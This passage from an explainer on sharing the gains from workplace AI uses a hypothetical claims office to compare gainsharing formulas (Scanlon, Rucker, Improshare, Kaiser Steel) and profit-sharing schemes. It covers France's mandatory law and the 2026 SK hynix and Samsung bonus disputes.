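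The company would get $0.6 million. According to GAO's *Productivity Sharing Programs* (1981), a study by the audit agency of the US Congress, the company's share is meant to pay for capital spending and keep the firm competitive. Here it would not cover the software bill, leaving the owners $0.3 million a year worse off than if they had never bought the system.

Part of this loss comes from bookkeeping. The system's $0.9 million cost includes $180,000 in wages for three people who check its output. If the plan counts them in the payroll, the pool shrinks to $2.22 million and the owners' loss to about $165,000. But the owners still lose money because the formula leaves out the cost of software. They keep 25 cents of each payroll dollar saved, so a system has to save four dollars of payroll for every dollar it costs before they break even. The claims system saves $2.67. An owner bound by this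 formula would refuse to buy it, even though it adds $1.5 million a year to what the office and its clerks can share.

Siegel and Weinberg also note that the Scanlon ratio isn't a true measure of productivity, because it depends on prices and wages as well as output per hour. If the insurers agreed to pay $26 a claim and nothing else changed, the office would owe its clerks a $360,000 bonus for work they were already doing.

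### The Rucker plan

During the Depression, Allen Rucker noticed a stable historical relationship between a firm's payroll and what he called production value, which is sales minus the materials and services the firm buys from outside. Economists would now call this value added. His plan uses the same two steps as Scanlon's, with production value in place of sales. Before installing it, a firm checks five to seven years of records, and it doesn't use the plan if the relationship between payroll and production value is unstable.

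Suppose the claims office buys all $4.2 million of its other inputs from outside. Its production value before AI is then $13.8 million, and payroll is 87 percent of that. The AI system is one more outside purchase, so production value falls to $12.9 million and the allowed payroll, still 87 percent, falls to $11.22 million. Subtracting the actual payroll of $9.6 million leaves a pool of about $1.62 million. The pool is smaller than under the Scanlon plan because the clerks in effect pay 87 percent of the software bill.

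Rucker plans have no standard split, but GAO reports that they base the workers' portion on labour's share of production value. If the clerks get 87 percent of the pool, they receive $1.41 million, or about $8,800 each, and the owners gain $94,000. If the firm pays out the whole pool, the owners lose $117,000. The clerks get nearly all of the gain in the first case and more than all of it in the second, because payroll is such a large share of this firm's production value. At a factory where payroll was 60 percent of production value, as in GAO's worked example, the owners would keep much more.

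The Rucker formula also gives the clerks a reason to keep the AI's cost down. If they cut usage fees by $100,000, the pool grows by $87,000. Under a Scanlon plan the pool wouldn't change, so the clerks would lose nothing by asking for more expensive software. But the Rucker formula could also lead clerks to oppose an expensive system that was worth buying.

### Improshare

Mitchell Fein, an industrial engineer, created Improshare (short for "improved productivity through sharing") in the 1970s. Kaufman (1998), in *The Effects of Gain Sharing on the Basic Wage*, lists its usual selling points: workers can understand it, it depends on something they can control, and management doesn't have to show them confidential accounts. It doesn't require committees, and firms normally introduce it without a vote.

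The formula works in hours:

- hours gained = base-period hours for the current output − hours actually worked
- bonus as a percentage of pay = half the hours gained ÷ hours actually worked

The clerks have gained 72,000 hours. Their half, 36,000 hours, is 12.5 percent of the 288,000 hours they now work, so each clerk gets a bonus of $7,500, at a total cost of $1.2 million. The owners keep the other $1.2 million of the payroll saving and have $0.3 million left after paying for the software.

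If a plan also covers supervisors and support staff, the firm scales up the base-period hours to include theirs. In GAO's example, a plant with 40 production workers and 20 others multiplies its standard hours by 1.5. The claims office would need a similar factor if it wanted its team leaders to share in the bonus.

### When the office grows or the price falls

The formulas also divide risk differently. The table shows the clerks' annual bonus in millions of dollars, with the change in the owners' profit in brackets. The Rucker column assumes the clerks receive 87 percent of the pool, and the extra-claims row assumes the AI bill and other costs rise in proportion to volume.

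| What happens | Scanlon | Rucker | Improshare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 clerks leave, same claims, same price | 1.80 (−0.30) | 1.41 (+0.09) | 1.20 (+0.30) |
| All 200 stay and handle 180,000 extra claims | 2.25 (+0.08) | 1.76 (+0.57) | 1.50 (+0.83) |
| 40 clerks leave and the price falls to $22.92 | 1.05 (−1.05) | 0.27 (−0.27) | 1.20 (−1.20) |
| Nobody leaves, same claims, same price | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) | 0 (−0.90) |

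Everyone does better if the office grows. With Improshare, each clerk's bonus is $7,500 whether 40 people leave or nobody does, but if the office grows, 40 more people collect it and the owners' gain nearly triples. This fits GAO's advice that a firm shouldn't consider these plans unless it can sell the extra output they may produce.

If the price is cut to $22.92 a claim, there is no net gain left to share, but under Improshare the firm still owes the clerks $1.2 million, two thirds of its old profit, because they have still saved 72,000 hours. The Rucker bonus shrinks to $270,000. A union would prefer Improshare until the firm started losing contracts to rivals that pay no bonus. An owner who expects AI to push prices down should prefer something like Rucker, or write into the plan that its terms will be renegotiated at the contract renewal date.

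### Whether AI counts as new equipment

Gainsharing began in factories, where employers worried that workers would collect a bonus for output that came from a new machine. Siegel and Weinberg say the Scanlon ratio may need adjusting when technology changes, and that labour and management bargain over each adjustment. GAO advises firms to include a fair method for adjusting the formula for new capital equipment, but does not propose a figure.

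Accounts differ on how Improshare treats savings from new technology. GAO describes the plan as unaffected by technology or capital equipment and mentions no special rule for either. According to Kaufman, when a firm makes a significant change in technology or buys equipment costing more than $15,000, it may revise the baseline so that it keeps 90 percent of the labour saving. This amounts to removing 80 percent of the saving from the baseline and splitting the rest equally between the firm and its workers, as usual.

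At the claims office, the rule would remove 57,600 of the 72,000 hours saved and lower the baseline from 0.5 hours per claim to 0.42. The clerks' half of the remaining 14,400 hours equals 2.5 percent of the hours worked, so the bonus falls from $7,500 per clerk to $1,500. The owners' gain rises from $0.3 million to $1.26 million. The definition of "equipment" therefore moves $960,000 a year from the clerks to the owners, far more than either side would usually gain or lose by negotiating the baseline.

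Management can fairly say that AI counts as equipment under this rule. The firm buys it, the purchase reduces hours, and its cost of $0.9 million a year is well above $15,000, even after adjusting for decades of inflation. The owners also need successful systems to cover the cost of failed ones. Suppose the office tries three systems for a year each, and only one works. The two failures cost $1.8 million. Under the ordinary Improshare split, the owners earn $0.3 million a year from the successful system and need six years to recover that loss. Under the equipment rule, they need about 17 months.

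The union responds that the claims office pays for its AI as it goes and can cancel, whereas a factory pays for a press before it makes a single part and may need years to earn the money back. If the owners kept 90 percent of a $2.4 million saving, they would have $2.16 million to cover a bill of $0.9 million. A press also runs at roughly the speed its maker built into it, but the AI system saves only half as many hours if the clerks don't help fix its mistakes. Their help raises the bonus of a clerk who stays from about $670 to $1,500 with the equipment rule and from about $3,330 to $7,500 without it, so dropping the rule gives clerks a much stronger reason to help.

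AI vendors also release new versions several times a year, and management could call each one a significant change in technology. The baseline would then drop after every release, and the clerks would have to beat the lower baseline to earn a bonus. Employees at DeSoto, a manufacturer that had a Scanlon plan in the 1970s, faced a milder version of this problem. Volatile raw material prices distorted the formula, so management had to adjust it, but the case study *The Scanlon Plantwide Incentive Plan* warns that employees lose trust in a formula that keeps changing.

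The union has the better argument about the 80 percent, and management about the bill. The office could settle the dispute by applying the equipment rule only to the hours the system would have saved without the clerks' help. On the earlier figures, that is 36,000 hours, which would make the bonus 7.5 percent, or $4,500 each. But nobody can observe this number if the clerks help from the first day, and measuring it in the opening weeks would give them a reason to start slowly.

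A simpler method converts the AI bill into hours. At $33.33 an hour, $0.9 million is 27,000 hours. Subtracting these from the 72,000 hours saved leaves 45,000. Paying the clerks for half of those gives them a bonus of 7.8 percent, or about $4,700 each. The clerks and the owners each get $750,000, half of the net gain. This method needs only an invoice and an agreed hourly wage. The deduction adjusts automatically when the vendor changes its prices, and a new version of the AI doesn't require renegotiating the baseline.

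The same fix works for a Scanlon plan. Taking the $0.9 million out of the pool before sharing leaves $1.5 million, of which the clerks get $1.125 million and the owners $375,000. In principle, the office can do this by lowering the base ratio from 66.7 to 61.7 percent.

### What gainsharing plans have achieved

So far, all the hours saved have come from software. Gainsharing's promoters claim that the bonus itself also raises productivity, so the workers' share partly pays for itself. If so, a firm would have more reason to share voluntarily.

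Kaufman (1992), in *The Effects of Improshare on Productivity*, analysed 112 replies to a questionnaire sent in 1988 to every known user of the plan. The median firm's productivity rose by about 8 percent in the first year and by 17.5 percent in total by the third, after which the gains levelled off. Much of the improvement came from fewer defects and less downtime. Fewer defects would also help an office that has to reopen claims it settled wrongly. Firms with 10 percent more workers gained about half a percentage point less in the first year, probably because each worker's effort hardly affects a bonus shared among many.

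If the bonus alone raised productivity by 8 percent, without software, the 720,000 claims would take about 333,000 hours instead of 360,000. The clerks would get a 4 percent bonus, and the owners would keep roughly $440,000 a year in savings, provided they could fill the freed hours with other work or let the payroll shrink. On those numbers, an owner should start a plan even without AI.

There are good reasons to discount these gains. The figures are self-reported, and more than half of the firms contacted didn't reply. Kaufman compared each firm with its own past, so the effects of anything else that changed in those years are counted as effects of the plan. He also notes that firms tended to adopt Improshare when they had money problems or were losing ground to competitors, and struggling firms often recover somewhat whatever they do. He could partly rule out the worry that only satisfied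 users replied, because firms in his sample had dropped 23.2 percent of the plans, compared with Fein's overall estimate of 15 to 20 percent.

Gainsharing bonuses may partly replace ordinary raises. In his later paper, Kaufman used the same survey to compare base wages at firms with Improshare to wages in their industries. The average first-year bonus was 6.7 percent. Two years after the plan began, base pay was lower by roughly half a percent for every 1 percent of first-year bonus. The estimate rests on fewer than 40 firms and is not statistically significant in some versions, but Kaufman found no sign that a higher bonus led to higher base pay. If the same held at the claims office, about half of the $7,500 bonus would replace raises the clerks would otherwise have received. A union that negotiates a gainsharing plan should therefore bargain over base pay separately and keep comparing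 it with pay elsewhere.

GAO's study is broader, but its evidence is weaker. GAO interviewed officials at 54 firms, 36 of which had gainsharing plans. The 24 that supplied financial figures saved an average of almost 17 percent of workforce costs. Savings averaged nearly 23 percent under plans more than five years old and 8.5 percent under younger ones. Plans may improve with age, but the same difference would appear if weak plans ended sooner. About four fifths of the firms reported better relations between labour and management, and almost half reported fewer grievances.

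Only nine of the firms had tried to find out where their savings came from, and only four of those could show any documents. GAO had promised the firms confidentiality and chose them from a list of 78 known or suspected users of such plans, when it thought about 1,000 firms had them. Only one of the 36 was a service business.

One of the failed plans GAO describes bears directly on automation. A manufacturer with sales of more than $600 million started a plan in one division, and bonuses averaged 9 percent. The parent company soon moved funds out of the division and laid off some of its workers. The remaining workers feared they would work themselves out of a job under the plan, and the firm dropped it after about six months. Workers at the claims office would have the same fear from the start, because the cash for the first bonus comes from the wages of 40 colleagues.

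*The Impact of Union-Management Cooperation on Productivity and Employment* (Schuster, 1983) has the strongest design. It uses monthly figures from nine plants, starting two years before a cooperative programme began and continuing for at least two years after it, so a researcher can see whether output was already rising beforehand. Productivity rose in six of eight firms. This is encouraging, but eight firms are too few to show much about which kinds of plan work, and the plants had no comparison group.

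Most evidence about Scanlon plans comes from single companies, as White complains in *The Scanlon Plan*, a dissertation on why some of the plans succeed. The most quoted example is Parker Pen, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics summarises from a 1970 case study. Over 14 years, the company paid a bonus in 142 of 168 months. The bonus averaged 20 percent of pay in the best year and 5.5 percent in the worst. Management thought the main benefit was that workers had become more willing to accept change.

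That record shows that a plan can last through good and bad years and keep paying. It is weak evidence that the plan raised productivity, because a Scanlon plan also pays a bonus when prices rise faster than wages. Market conditions can also cause losses. A metal products maker in GAO's study had savings of $64,500 in five months of its first year and losses of $96,000 in the other seven, which the company blamed on an industry slump that the workers could not control.

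Researchers disagree about how much the committees matter. Schuster, who studied many companies, came to believe that involving employees in decisions is the key to a successful plan. But Improshare doesn't depend on committees, and the firms in Kaufman's study still reported large gains. For an office installing AI, the case for committees seems fairly strong, since the clerks find out which claims the system gets wrong. In a Scanlon plan, they take such problems to a committee, which can fix cheap ones immediately and pass expensive ones up to a second committee. The second committee also reviews the accounts and announces the bonus.

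None of these studies observed software doing a fifth of the work. They suggest that a bonus can raise productivity moderately, though probably by less than the surveys report. They give little guidance on how to divide a gain that comes mostly from something the firm bought. The plan that came closest to addressing automation directly was at a California steel mill.

### The Kaiser Steel plan of 1963

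By the late 1950s, the Kaiser Steel plant at Fontana, California, made too little profit and had a bad pay system. Around 40 percent of the workers were on individual incentives, and some relatively unskilled workers in this group earned far more than skilled colleagues outside it. Workers quit, filed grievances and walked out without union approval. The company needed to modernise to compete with foreign steel and other metals, and the union expected modernisation to eliminate jobs.

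During the national steel strike of 1959, Kaiser broke with the other steel companies and signed its own agreement with the United Steelworkers. It set up a nine-member committee, with members from the company, the union and the public, to work out how to share the company's future progress. The committee took more than two years to produce a plan. About 7,000 employees were eligible to vote on it, according to Time magazine, and 74 percent of the votes were in favour. The plan took effect on March 1, 1963, for four years.

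Workers in the plan received 32.5 percent of any reduction in the cost of producing a ton of steel, including savings on materials and supplies. The committee set that figure by averaging labour's share of total production costs over ten years. It adjusted the baseline for changes in the cost of living and in material prices. Workers received part of their share as a monthly bonus. The rest went into a reserve that paid for matching the wage and benefit increases the union won at other steel companies. If the reserve ran short, Kaiser had to make up the difference.

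The guarantee for displaced workers was as important as the bonus. Nobody would be laid off because a new machine took over their job. The company would move them to other work or into an "employment reserve", and a worker who moved to a lower-paid job kept the old rate for a year. The workforce could shrink only as people left voluntarily. In exchange, management gained more freedom to bring in new machinery and methods, and expected to phase out individual incentives. Workers already on incentives could keep them, or take a lump sum worth two years of incentive pay and join the sharing plan.

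At the claims office, the Kaiser formula would share the fall in the cost of a claim, including software, from $22.50 to $20.42. At 32.5 percent, the clerks would get $487,500, or about $3,050 each. But 32.5 percent was labour's share of costs in a steel mill. In the claims office, payroll was 74 percent of costs before AI, so the committee's method would give the clerks $1.11 million, or about $6,900 each. A negotiator who borrows the Kaiser plan should use its method to calculate a new percentage from the firm's own costs. The owners gain at either percentage, because the formula shares only the savings left after they have paid for the software.

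The job guarantee would delay the bonus until the second year, because resignations alone would shrink the payroll too slowly to produce a net gain in the first.

Kaiser's plan started well. In the first year, workers' payments averaged about 18 percent of standard hourly pay, including the money held in reserve. Almost 30 percent of the incentive workers switched over, and membership rose from 4,000 to more than 5,000. Many of the cost-saving changes came from hourly and clerical workers. Wildcat strikes and grievances declined, and the company went from a loss of $5.2 million in 1962 to a profit of $11.3 million in 1963, though the plan was surely not the only reason. The bonus then swung widely, as the figures collected by the Bureau of Labor Statistics show:

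| Period | Bonus as a share of standard hourly pay |
|---|---|
| First year of the plan | about 18% (including reserve) |
| 1965 | 5.28% |
| 1967 | 6.56% |
| 1968 | 15.27% |
| 1969 | 18.42% |
| 1970 | 12.31% |
| February 1971 | no payment |

The early drop happened because senior workers took long holidays under a new vacation scheme and the national steel settlements moved a growing part of the savings into the reserve. In effect, Kaiser's workers were paying out of their own share for raises that steelworkers elsewhere got without a sharing plan. People who had given up their incentives worked beside colleagues who had kept theirs and earned more. Grievances multiplied, and the company had to put a substantial number of workers back on a modified incentive system.

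In 1967, the committee rewrote the plan and the employees voted by nearly two to one to extend it to February 1972. The new version abolished the reserve, so workers received almost all of their share as a bonus. Kaiser took over the full cost of matching industry raises, but counted it as a labour cost, which reduced the savings to be shared. Bonuses recovered for two years, then fell again as costs rose and orders dropped.

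Participation peaked at nearly 73 percent in 1965 and fell to a little over 57 percent by 1970. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to the weaker connection between effort and reward. Workers on individual incentives earned more in any week they worked harder, while those in the sharing plan could work just as hard, see their bonus fall because steel orders were down, and feel that the company had cut their pay.

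The job guarantee worked better than the bonus. It reduced resistance to modernisation, especially among clerical and technical workers, and cost the company very little. Kaiser's employees also generally earned more than the steel industry average in these years. Time reported that other steel companies feared the plan would take away management's right to decide how to spend its income and would show union officials the company's most private figures. Only one smaller firm, Alan Wood, set up something similar.

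How the plan ended is unclear. Its extended term ran out in February 1972, the same month the Steelworkers local at Fontana began a 43-day strike that shut the mill. Cushing (2013), in *Fontana Kaiser Steel strike 1972 and smog*, describes the strike because the company used it to photograph the sky without smoke from the mill, and doesn't connect it to the sharing plan. The timing makes a connection plausible but could be a coincidence.

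## Paying a share of company profit

Under gainsharing, the two sides must agree on how much the AI saved, and the claims office could spend months arguing over that figure. Profit sharing avoids the argument, because the company already has to work out its profit for its tax return. But the bonus then depends on everything that affects profit, and AI may be only a small part of that.

Suppose the office already pays its clerks 10 percent of profit. Before AI, the pool is $180,000. Once the system is working and 40 clerks have left, the pool is $330,000. The plan has passed on $150,000, a tenth of the $1.5 million net gain. Each remaining clerk gets about $1,160 more, but more than a third of that increase comes from splitting the pool among 40 fewer people.

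| What happens | Profit | Bonus pool | Bonus per clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI, 200 clerks | $1.8 million | $180,000 | $900 |
| 40 clerks leave, same claims, same price | $3.3 million | $330,000 | $2,063 |
| All 200 stay and handle 180,000 extra claims | $4.125 million | $412,500 | $2,063 |
| 40 clerks leave and the price falls to $22.92 | $1.8 million | $180,000 | $1,125 |
| Nobody leaves, same claims, same price | $0.9 million | $90,000 | $450 |

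The owners never owe a bonus on money they haven't received. If the price falls to $22.92, they pay $180,000, compared with $1.2 million under Improshare. But the clerks carry more risk. In the last row, their bonus halves because management found no work for the hours they had freed.

An office that starts the plan on the day it installs the software pays out the full $330,000, including $180,000 from profit unrelated to AI.

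### Settling the terms

The parties first have to agree on a definition of profit. Operating profit is what remains after running costs but before interest and tax. Suppose the owners borrow $10 million against the business at 8 percent. The interest is $0.8 million a year, so a plan based on pre-tax profit would pay the clerks $250,000 instead of $330,000, though they had done nothing differently. A plan based on operating profit would still pay $330,000. A union should therefore ask for operating profit, though shareholders may object because interest, tax and new investment all have to come out of what is left after the profit share is paid.

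Firms also have to choose whether a profit-sharing plan covers the whole company or only part of it. If the claims office were one of ten identical offices and only this one had installed AI, a company-wide plan would spread the extra $150,000 over 1,960 clerks, or about $77 each. A plan for the one office would keep the money among its own clerks but exclude those in the other nine offices, whose profits may have helped pay for the software.

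To give the clerks half of the net gain, $750,000, the office would have to share about 23 percent of its profit. It could instead share half of any profit above the $1.8 million it earned before AI. That would pay the same $750,000 without anyone timing claims, and would pay nothing in a year when profit was back at its old level. Price changes would still raise or lower the clerks' payment, which they would not do under a plan based on hours.

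A firm can also pay no bonus below a threshold and the full percentage of all profit above it. The risk is that owners can shift expenses to avoid paying the bonus. If the office paid 10 percent of all profit once profit reached $3 million, owners who were just over that amount could save $300,000 by booking a small bill a month early.

A cap limits the payment to each person or the size of the whole pool. It doesn't affect payouts in an ordinary year but greatly reduces them in a windfall year. In 2026, unions at two South Korean manufacturers, Hanwha Aerospace and HD Hyundai Electric, demanded the removal of their caps, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026).

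Finally, the parties have to decide how to divide the pool. Suppose the claims office includes ten managers who earn $120,000 each. Equal shares would give everyone $1,941. Shares proportional to pay would give a clerk $1,833 and a manager $3,667. Mexico, which requires companies to share 10 percent of their profits, divides half of the pool equally and half in proportion to wages. Under that rule, a clerk would get $1,887 and a manager $2,804.

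### France's compulsory scheme

Companies that choose to share profits are often doing well already, so comparing them with other companies is a poor way to measure the effects of profit sharing. A French law avoids this problem because it was mandatory. In 1967, President Charles de Gaulle ordered every firm with more than 100 employees to share part of its profit, and from 1991 the law covered firms with more than 50. *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, 2023) uses that extension as an experiment.

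The legal formula has not changed since 1967:

- bonus pool = ½ × (payroll ÷ value added) × (net profit − 5% of shareholders' equity)

Shareholders' equity is the owners' stake in the company, as recorded in its accounts. Lawmakers regarded 5 percent a year as a fair return on that stake, and workers share only the profit above it, which economists call excess profit. Most firms divide the workers' share largely in proportion to wages. In 1990, a worker could receive at most 63 percent of the average private-sector wage per year, and firms had to carry anything above that limit over to later years.

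Suppose the claims office pays 25 percent tax and has equity of $6 million, so the first $300,000 of net profit belongs to the owners. Before AI, payroll is 87 percent of value added, and the clerks' pool is half that percentage, or 43.5 percent, of the remaining $1.05 million, which is about $457,000. After AI, payroll falls to 74 percent of value added, and the pool is 37 percent of $2.175 million, or about $809,000. The pool grows by $353,000, nearly a quarter of the net gain.

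The clerks' payout would have grown by another $136,000 if their percentage had not dropped. When a firm replaces payroll with software, wages become a smaller part of value added, so the French formula lowers the workers' percentage just as profit rises. A firm that copies the formula when it installs AI should fix the percentage at its level before the software arrived.

Nimier-David and colleagues found signs that firms stayed small to avoid the law. Before 1991, there were 22 percent more firms with 95 to 99 employees than they would have expected, and the excess vanished once the threshold moved. Payroll records suggest that these firms were not just under-reporting their staff. Firms just under the threshold were also more profitable per employee than those just over it. Employers clearly thought the scheme would cost them money, even though profit-sharing payments were exempt from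 payroll tax. Firms with 35 to 85 employees could have had the same tax break by sharing profit voluntarily, but only 6.8 percent of them shared any in 1989. That fits the prediction by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas that firms will not share unless required to.

The main test compared firms that had 55 to 85 employees just before the reform with smaller firms (35 to 45), which the law never covered, and larger ones (120 to 300), which it already covered. The sample included 11,374 firms from 1985 to 1997. Two comparison groups help because France went into recession in 1992, and a recession can affect small and large firms differently. The three groups had followed parallel paths before the reform.

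At firms that began sharing profit because of the law, workers' share of value added rose by 1.8 percentage points and the owners' share fell by 1.4. The government paid for most of the difference, because firms deduct the bonus from their taxable profit. Base wages did not fall on average, and workers' total pay rose by about 3.5 percent. The claims office's 10 percent profit share is worth almost the same to a clerk, 3.4 percent of pay.

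Lower-paid workers, including clerks, manual workers, supervisors and technicians, kept the whole bonus. Managers and engineers got smaller raises in base pay, which cancelled out their bonus. Nimier-David and colleagues suggest that firms could not hold down lower-paid workers' wages because France has a high minimum wage and collective agreements cover nearly everyone. An American office without a union has neither constraint, so Kaufman's estimate that about half of an Improshare bonus replaced ordinary raises may be a better guide there.

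Productivity did not change. Across all firms with 55 to 85 employees, the estimates rule out a gain of more than 0.25 percent on one standard measure. The law led only about 30 percent of these firms to start sharing profit, so the gain at those firms was at most about 0.8 percent. Sick leave and overtime did not change either. Investment fell slightly, but by too little to distinguish from zero.

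Investment probably held up in France because owners keep a normal return before sharing profit. Nimier-David and colleagues cite a study that found larger cuts in investment and productivity in Peru, where the law covers all profit after tax. The French design looks better for a government that wants workers to share in the gains from AI without discouraging firms from buying it, but it raises no revenue for retraining people who lose their jobs.

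The scheme also made workers' incomes only slightly less stable. Four in five firms with excess profit in one year had it again the next, and the bonus was a small part of pay. Nimier-David and colleagues calculate that a moderately cautious worker would value a euro of profit share at 89 cents of guaranteed pay, and a very cautious one at 62 cents.

The French study has a serious limit for employers considering a plan. Workers received the money because the law required it, so they may have felt no reason to give anything in return. A voluntary offer could have a different effect.

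### Voluntary plans and the weavers of American Velvet

Studies of voluntary plans usually find that profit sharing raises productivity by 3 to 5 percent. Nimier-David and colleagues include the main meta-analysis, by Doucouliagos and colleagues (2020), in this group. Pooling many studies makes an estimate more precise, but it cannot remove a bias that most of them share. If firms adopt profit sharing when they expect a good few years, every study's estimate will include some growth that the plan didn't cause. This kind of bias can be large. In a simple comparison of French firms, payroll was a much smaller share of value added at those with profit sharing, as if workers were paying for their own bonuses. The effect disappeared when Nimier-David and colleagues looked only at firms that the law had forced to share profits.

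Whether the claims office's owners gain or lose depends on how much time the clerks save. If a 10 percent share led the 160 clerks to do the same work in 4 percent less time, and the office could turn the saved hours into money, profit before the bonus would rise by about $370,000. The owners' 90 percent would then be worth almost exactly what they had without the plan. With a 5 percent saving, they would come out ahead. With no gain, as in France, they would be $330,000 poorer.

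Profit sharing may also make workers more willing to accept new machinery, a benefit that these averages miss. The best example is American Velvet, a New England textile firm with about 500 workers. In 1939, it doubled each weaver's load from two looms to four, and the weavers went on a long strike. Afterwards, the company began paying about 30 percent of its pre-tax profit into a fund, which it shared out in proportion to each person's earnings. The plan became part of the union contract. The load rose to six looms in 1956 and eight in 1963, both times by agreement. The union objected only briefly and mostly asked for technical improvements to make the change easier.

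According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the firm made a profit and paid a bonus every year, and as of 1968 had not had a strike since 1939. But the profit share was one of several reasons for the weavers to cooperate. The newer looms needed less attention and effort, and management tried to win over the union's officers before each change. The weavers also knew that an unprofitable plant might move, and low-wage mills in the South were already competing for its customers. The Bureau gives no figures for how many weavers' jobs the extra looms eliminated.

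The company's eligibility rule is worth copying. Anyone who had worked at least 160 hours in the year received a share unless they had quit or the company had dismissed them for cause. A worker laid off in June would still receive a bonus based on half a year's earnings. At the claims office, a 30 percent share would come to $990,000 a year, or about $6,190 for each clerk who stays, and the 40 who leave would also get a share in their last year.

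### SK hynix

The largest sums in recent profit-sharing disputes were at two South Korean chipmakers, SK hynix and Samsung Electronics, which were earning record profits from chips for AI data centres. The bonuses came from selling those chips, not from automating the recipients' work. The cases are therefore poor evidence about how to share automation savings, but very good evidence about how workers, managers and shareholders behave when a bonus set as a simple percentage of profit suddenly becomes very large.

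In 2025, SK hynix agreed to put 10 percent of its operating profit into an uncapped cash bonus pool every year for ten years. The company expected an operating profit of 250 trillion won ($179 billion) for 2026 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix labor, management reach tentative agreement for 2026 wages*). A tenth of that is 25 trillion won, or about 700 million won (roughly $510,000) for each of some 35,000 employees.

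The claims office also shares 10 percent of its profit, but each clerk gets only $2,063 because profit per worker is $20,600, compared with about $5 million at SK hynix. A union that copies only SK hynix's percentage could end up with very little.

When the sums became this large, management asked to pay up to 70 percent of the bonus in company shares. The unions objected that the bonus's value would then depend on the share price. This was a reasonable concern, since the price had fallen from 2.919 million won on June 22 to 1.5 million in mid-August. A bonus of 420 million won paid in shares at the June price would have been worth about 216 million eight weeks later. The unions also objected that the company was rewriting a ten-year agreement after one year.

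On August 20, negotiators at SK hynix agreed on bonuses paid 60 percent in shares and 40 percent in cash, with an option to take up to 80 percent in cash in the first year. Five days later, members of the two production workers' unions rejected the deal by 7,535 votes to 7,510 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix unions reject wage deal over stock-based bonuses*). Management then offered half in cash and half in shares, and 57 percent voted for it on September 16. *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash* (Nam, 2026) adds that the scheme should run until 2034 and that the company may defer up to 3 percent of wages in a year when it makes a loss.

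The technicians' and office workers' union had already accepted the 60–40 split, but its members also expect the better terms. Some employees had formed a fourth union in protest, with cash bonuses as its first priority.

The 10 percent share did not change. Anyone can check the amount against the published accounts, so neither side could dispute the size of the pool. They disagreed over the form of payment, and the 2025 promise to pay in cash lasted less than a year. A written plan needs to fix the form of payment as firmly as the percentage.

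### Samsung

Samsung's workers wanted something similar, in part because SK hynix had paid bonuses more than three times the size of theirs the year before. Their largest union demanded 15 percent of operating profit and planned an 18-day strike by about 48,000 members. On May 20, 2026, with the government mediating, the two sides agreed to put 10.5 percent of the chip division's profit into a new special bonus. It has no cap, and the company will pay it in shares.

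The plan runs for ten years and pays out only if the chip division earns more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028 and more than 100 trillion a year from 2029 to 2035 (Shim and Yang, 2026, *Samsung strike averted but bonuses of $416,000 for some stoke concern*). If the division earned 201 trillion won, the pool would be about 21 trillion, or an average of 270 million won for each of the 78,000 eligible employees, but at 199 trillion they would get nothing. This cutoff is unlikely to matter for 2026, since Samsung as a whole earned 107.4 trillion won in the third quarter alone. It could matter a great deal in a weaker year, when workers will want to check how the company assigned its costs.

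Samsung will distribute 40 percent of the pool across the whole chip division and the other 60 percent among its business units according to their performance. Financial News' *Path opened for bonuses of up to 600 million won* (2026) estimates that an employee in the memory business with a salary of 100 million won could receive up to 600 million won. Someone with the same salary in the less successful units that design or manufacture other chips could receive about 200 million won. Both estimates include the company's older bonus. Staff who make phones, televisions and appliances are outside the plan, and the company gave them each 6 million won in shares.

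A split like this would be a reasonable compromise at the claims office. Suppose its 160 clerks work in two equal units, and the software suits one unit's claims so well that it earns 80 percent of the profit. The bonuses from the $330,000 pool would then be:

| How the office divides the pool | Clerk in the unit that AI suits | Clerk in the other unit |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $2,063 | $2,063 |
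| 40% equally, 60% by unit profit | $2,805 | $1,320 |
| All by unit profit | $3,300 | $825 |

Rewarding a unit for its profit makes sense if its staff produced that profit. Here the difference in profit between units comes from which claims a clerk happens to process, so there is a good case for sharing more than 40 percent equally.

Samsung workers voted in line with the bonuses they stood to receive. The deal passed on May 27 with 73.7 percent in favour, including 80.6 percent of voters in the largest union but only 21.1 percent in the second-largest, the National Samsung Electronics Union. About 18,000 people then left the largest union, which lost its majority status in early June, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Two rival unions each grew to more than 20,000 members. The deal gave workers one of the biggest bonuses in the country's history,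 but it weakened the largest union's position for the next round of bargaining.

The dispute continued into December. A union of mostly device-division staff had asked a court to suspend the agreement, but the court refused because that union had left the joint bargaining team before the vote. The National Samsung Electronics Union, which had stayed in the team, then held a vote on December 3 in which more than 96 percent refused to ratify the chip bonus, on a turnout of 55 percent. All of the union's delegates from the chip division resigned in protest (박, 2026, *삼성전자 전삼노 "성과급 추인 거절"…초기업 "합의 유효"*).

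The union argues that it authorised others to negotiate a wage agreement for 2026, not a bonus plan for ten years, and it wants one standard for every division. But its own negotiators signed the deal in May. On December 7, Samsung replied that the agreement is valid and that it won't renegotiate (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 전삼노 성과급 재협상 요구 거부…"기존 합의 유효"*). The union plans to ask a court to block the payment.

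### Shareholders and the right to strike over profit

Some shareholders have taken legal action over both agreements. Lee (2026) reports in *Shareholder group files criminal complaints over Samsung, SK hynix bonus deals* that a group of small investors filed criminal complaints against the chief executives of both companies on July 22. The police opened investigations. The group argues that promising workers a fixed share of operating profit gives away money that belongs to the owners, and that only a shareholders' meeting can approve such a promise. Other shareholders have sued SK hynix's chief executive on similar grounds.

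The group's leader, Min Kyung-kwon, also planned a civil suit to have the Samsung deal declared legally non-existent, according to 뉴스토마토's *(단독)삼성전자 성과급 합의 무효 넘어 '부존재' 다툰다…주주단체 소송 추진* (2026). He relies on Supreme Court precedent that a bonus tied to a whole company's operating profit is not a wage, and argues that a union therefore cannot include it in a collective agreement. A court would first have to decide whether an individual shareholder may bring such a case.

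Samsung will put the bonus to a shareholder vote at its annual meeting in March 2027 and pay it soon afterwards (Jie, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to pay chip division special bonus in spring 2027*). The vote is a sensible precaution, but it comes ten months after the staff voted. A listed company would do better to ask its shareholders before it makes the offer, because workers who already expect the money will see a rejection as a broken promise.

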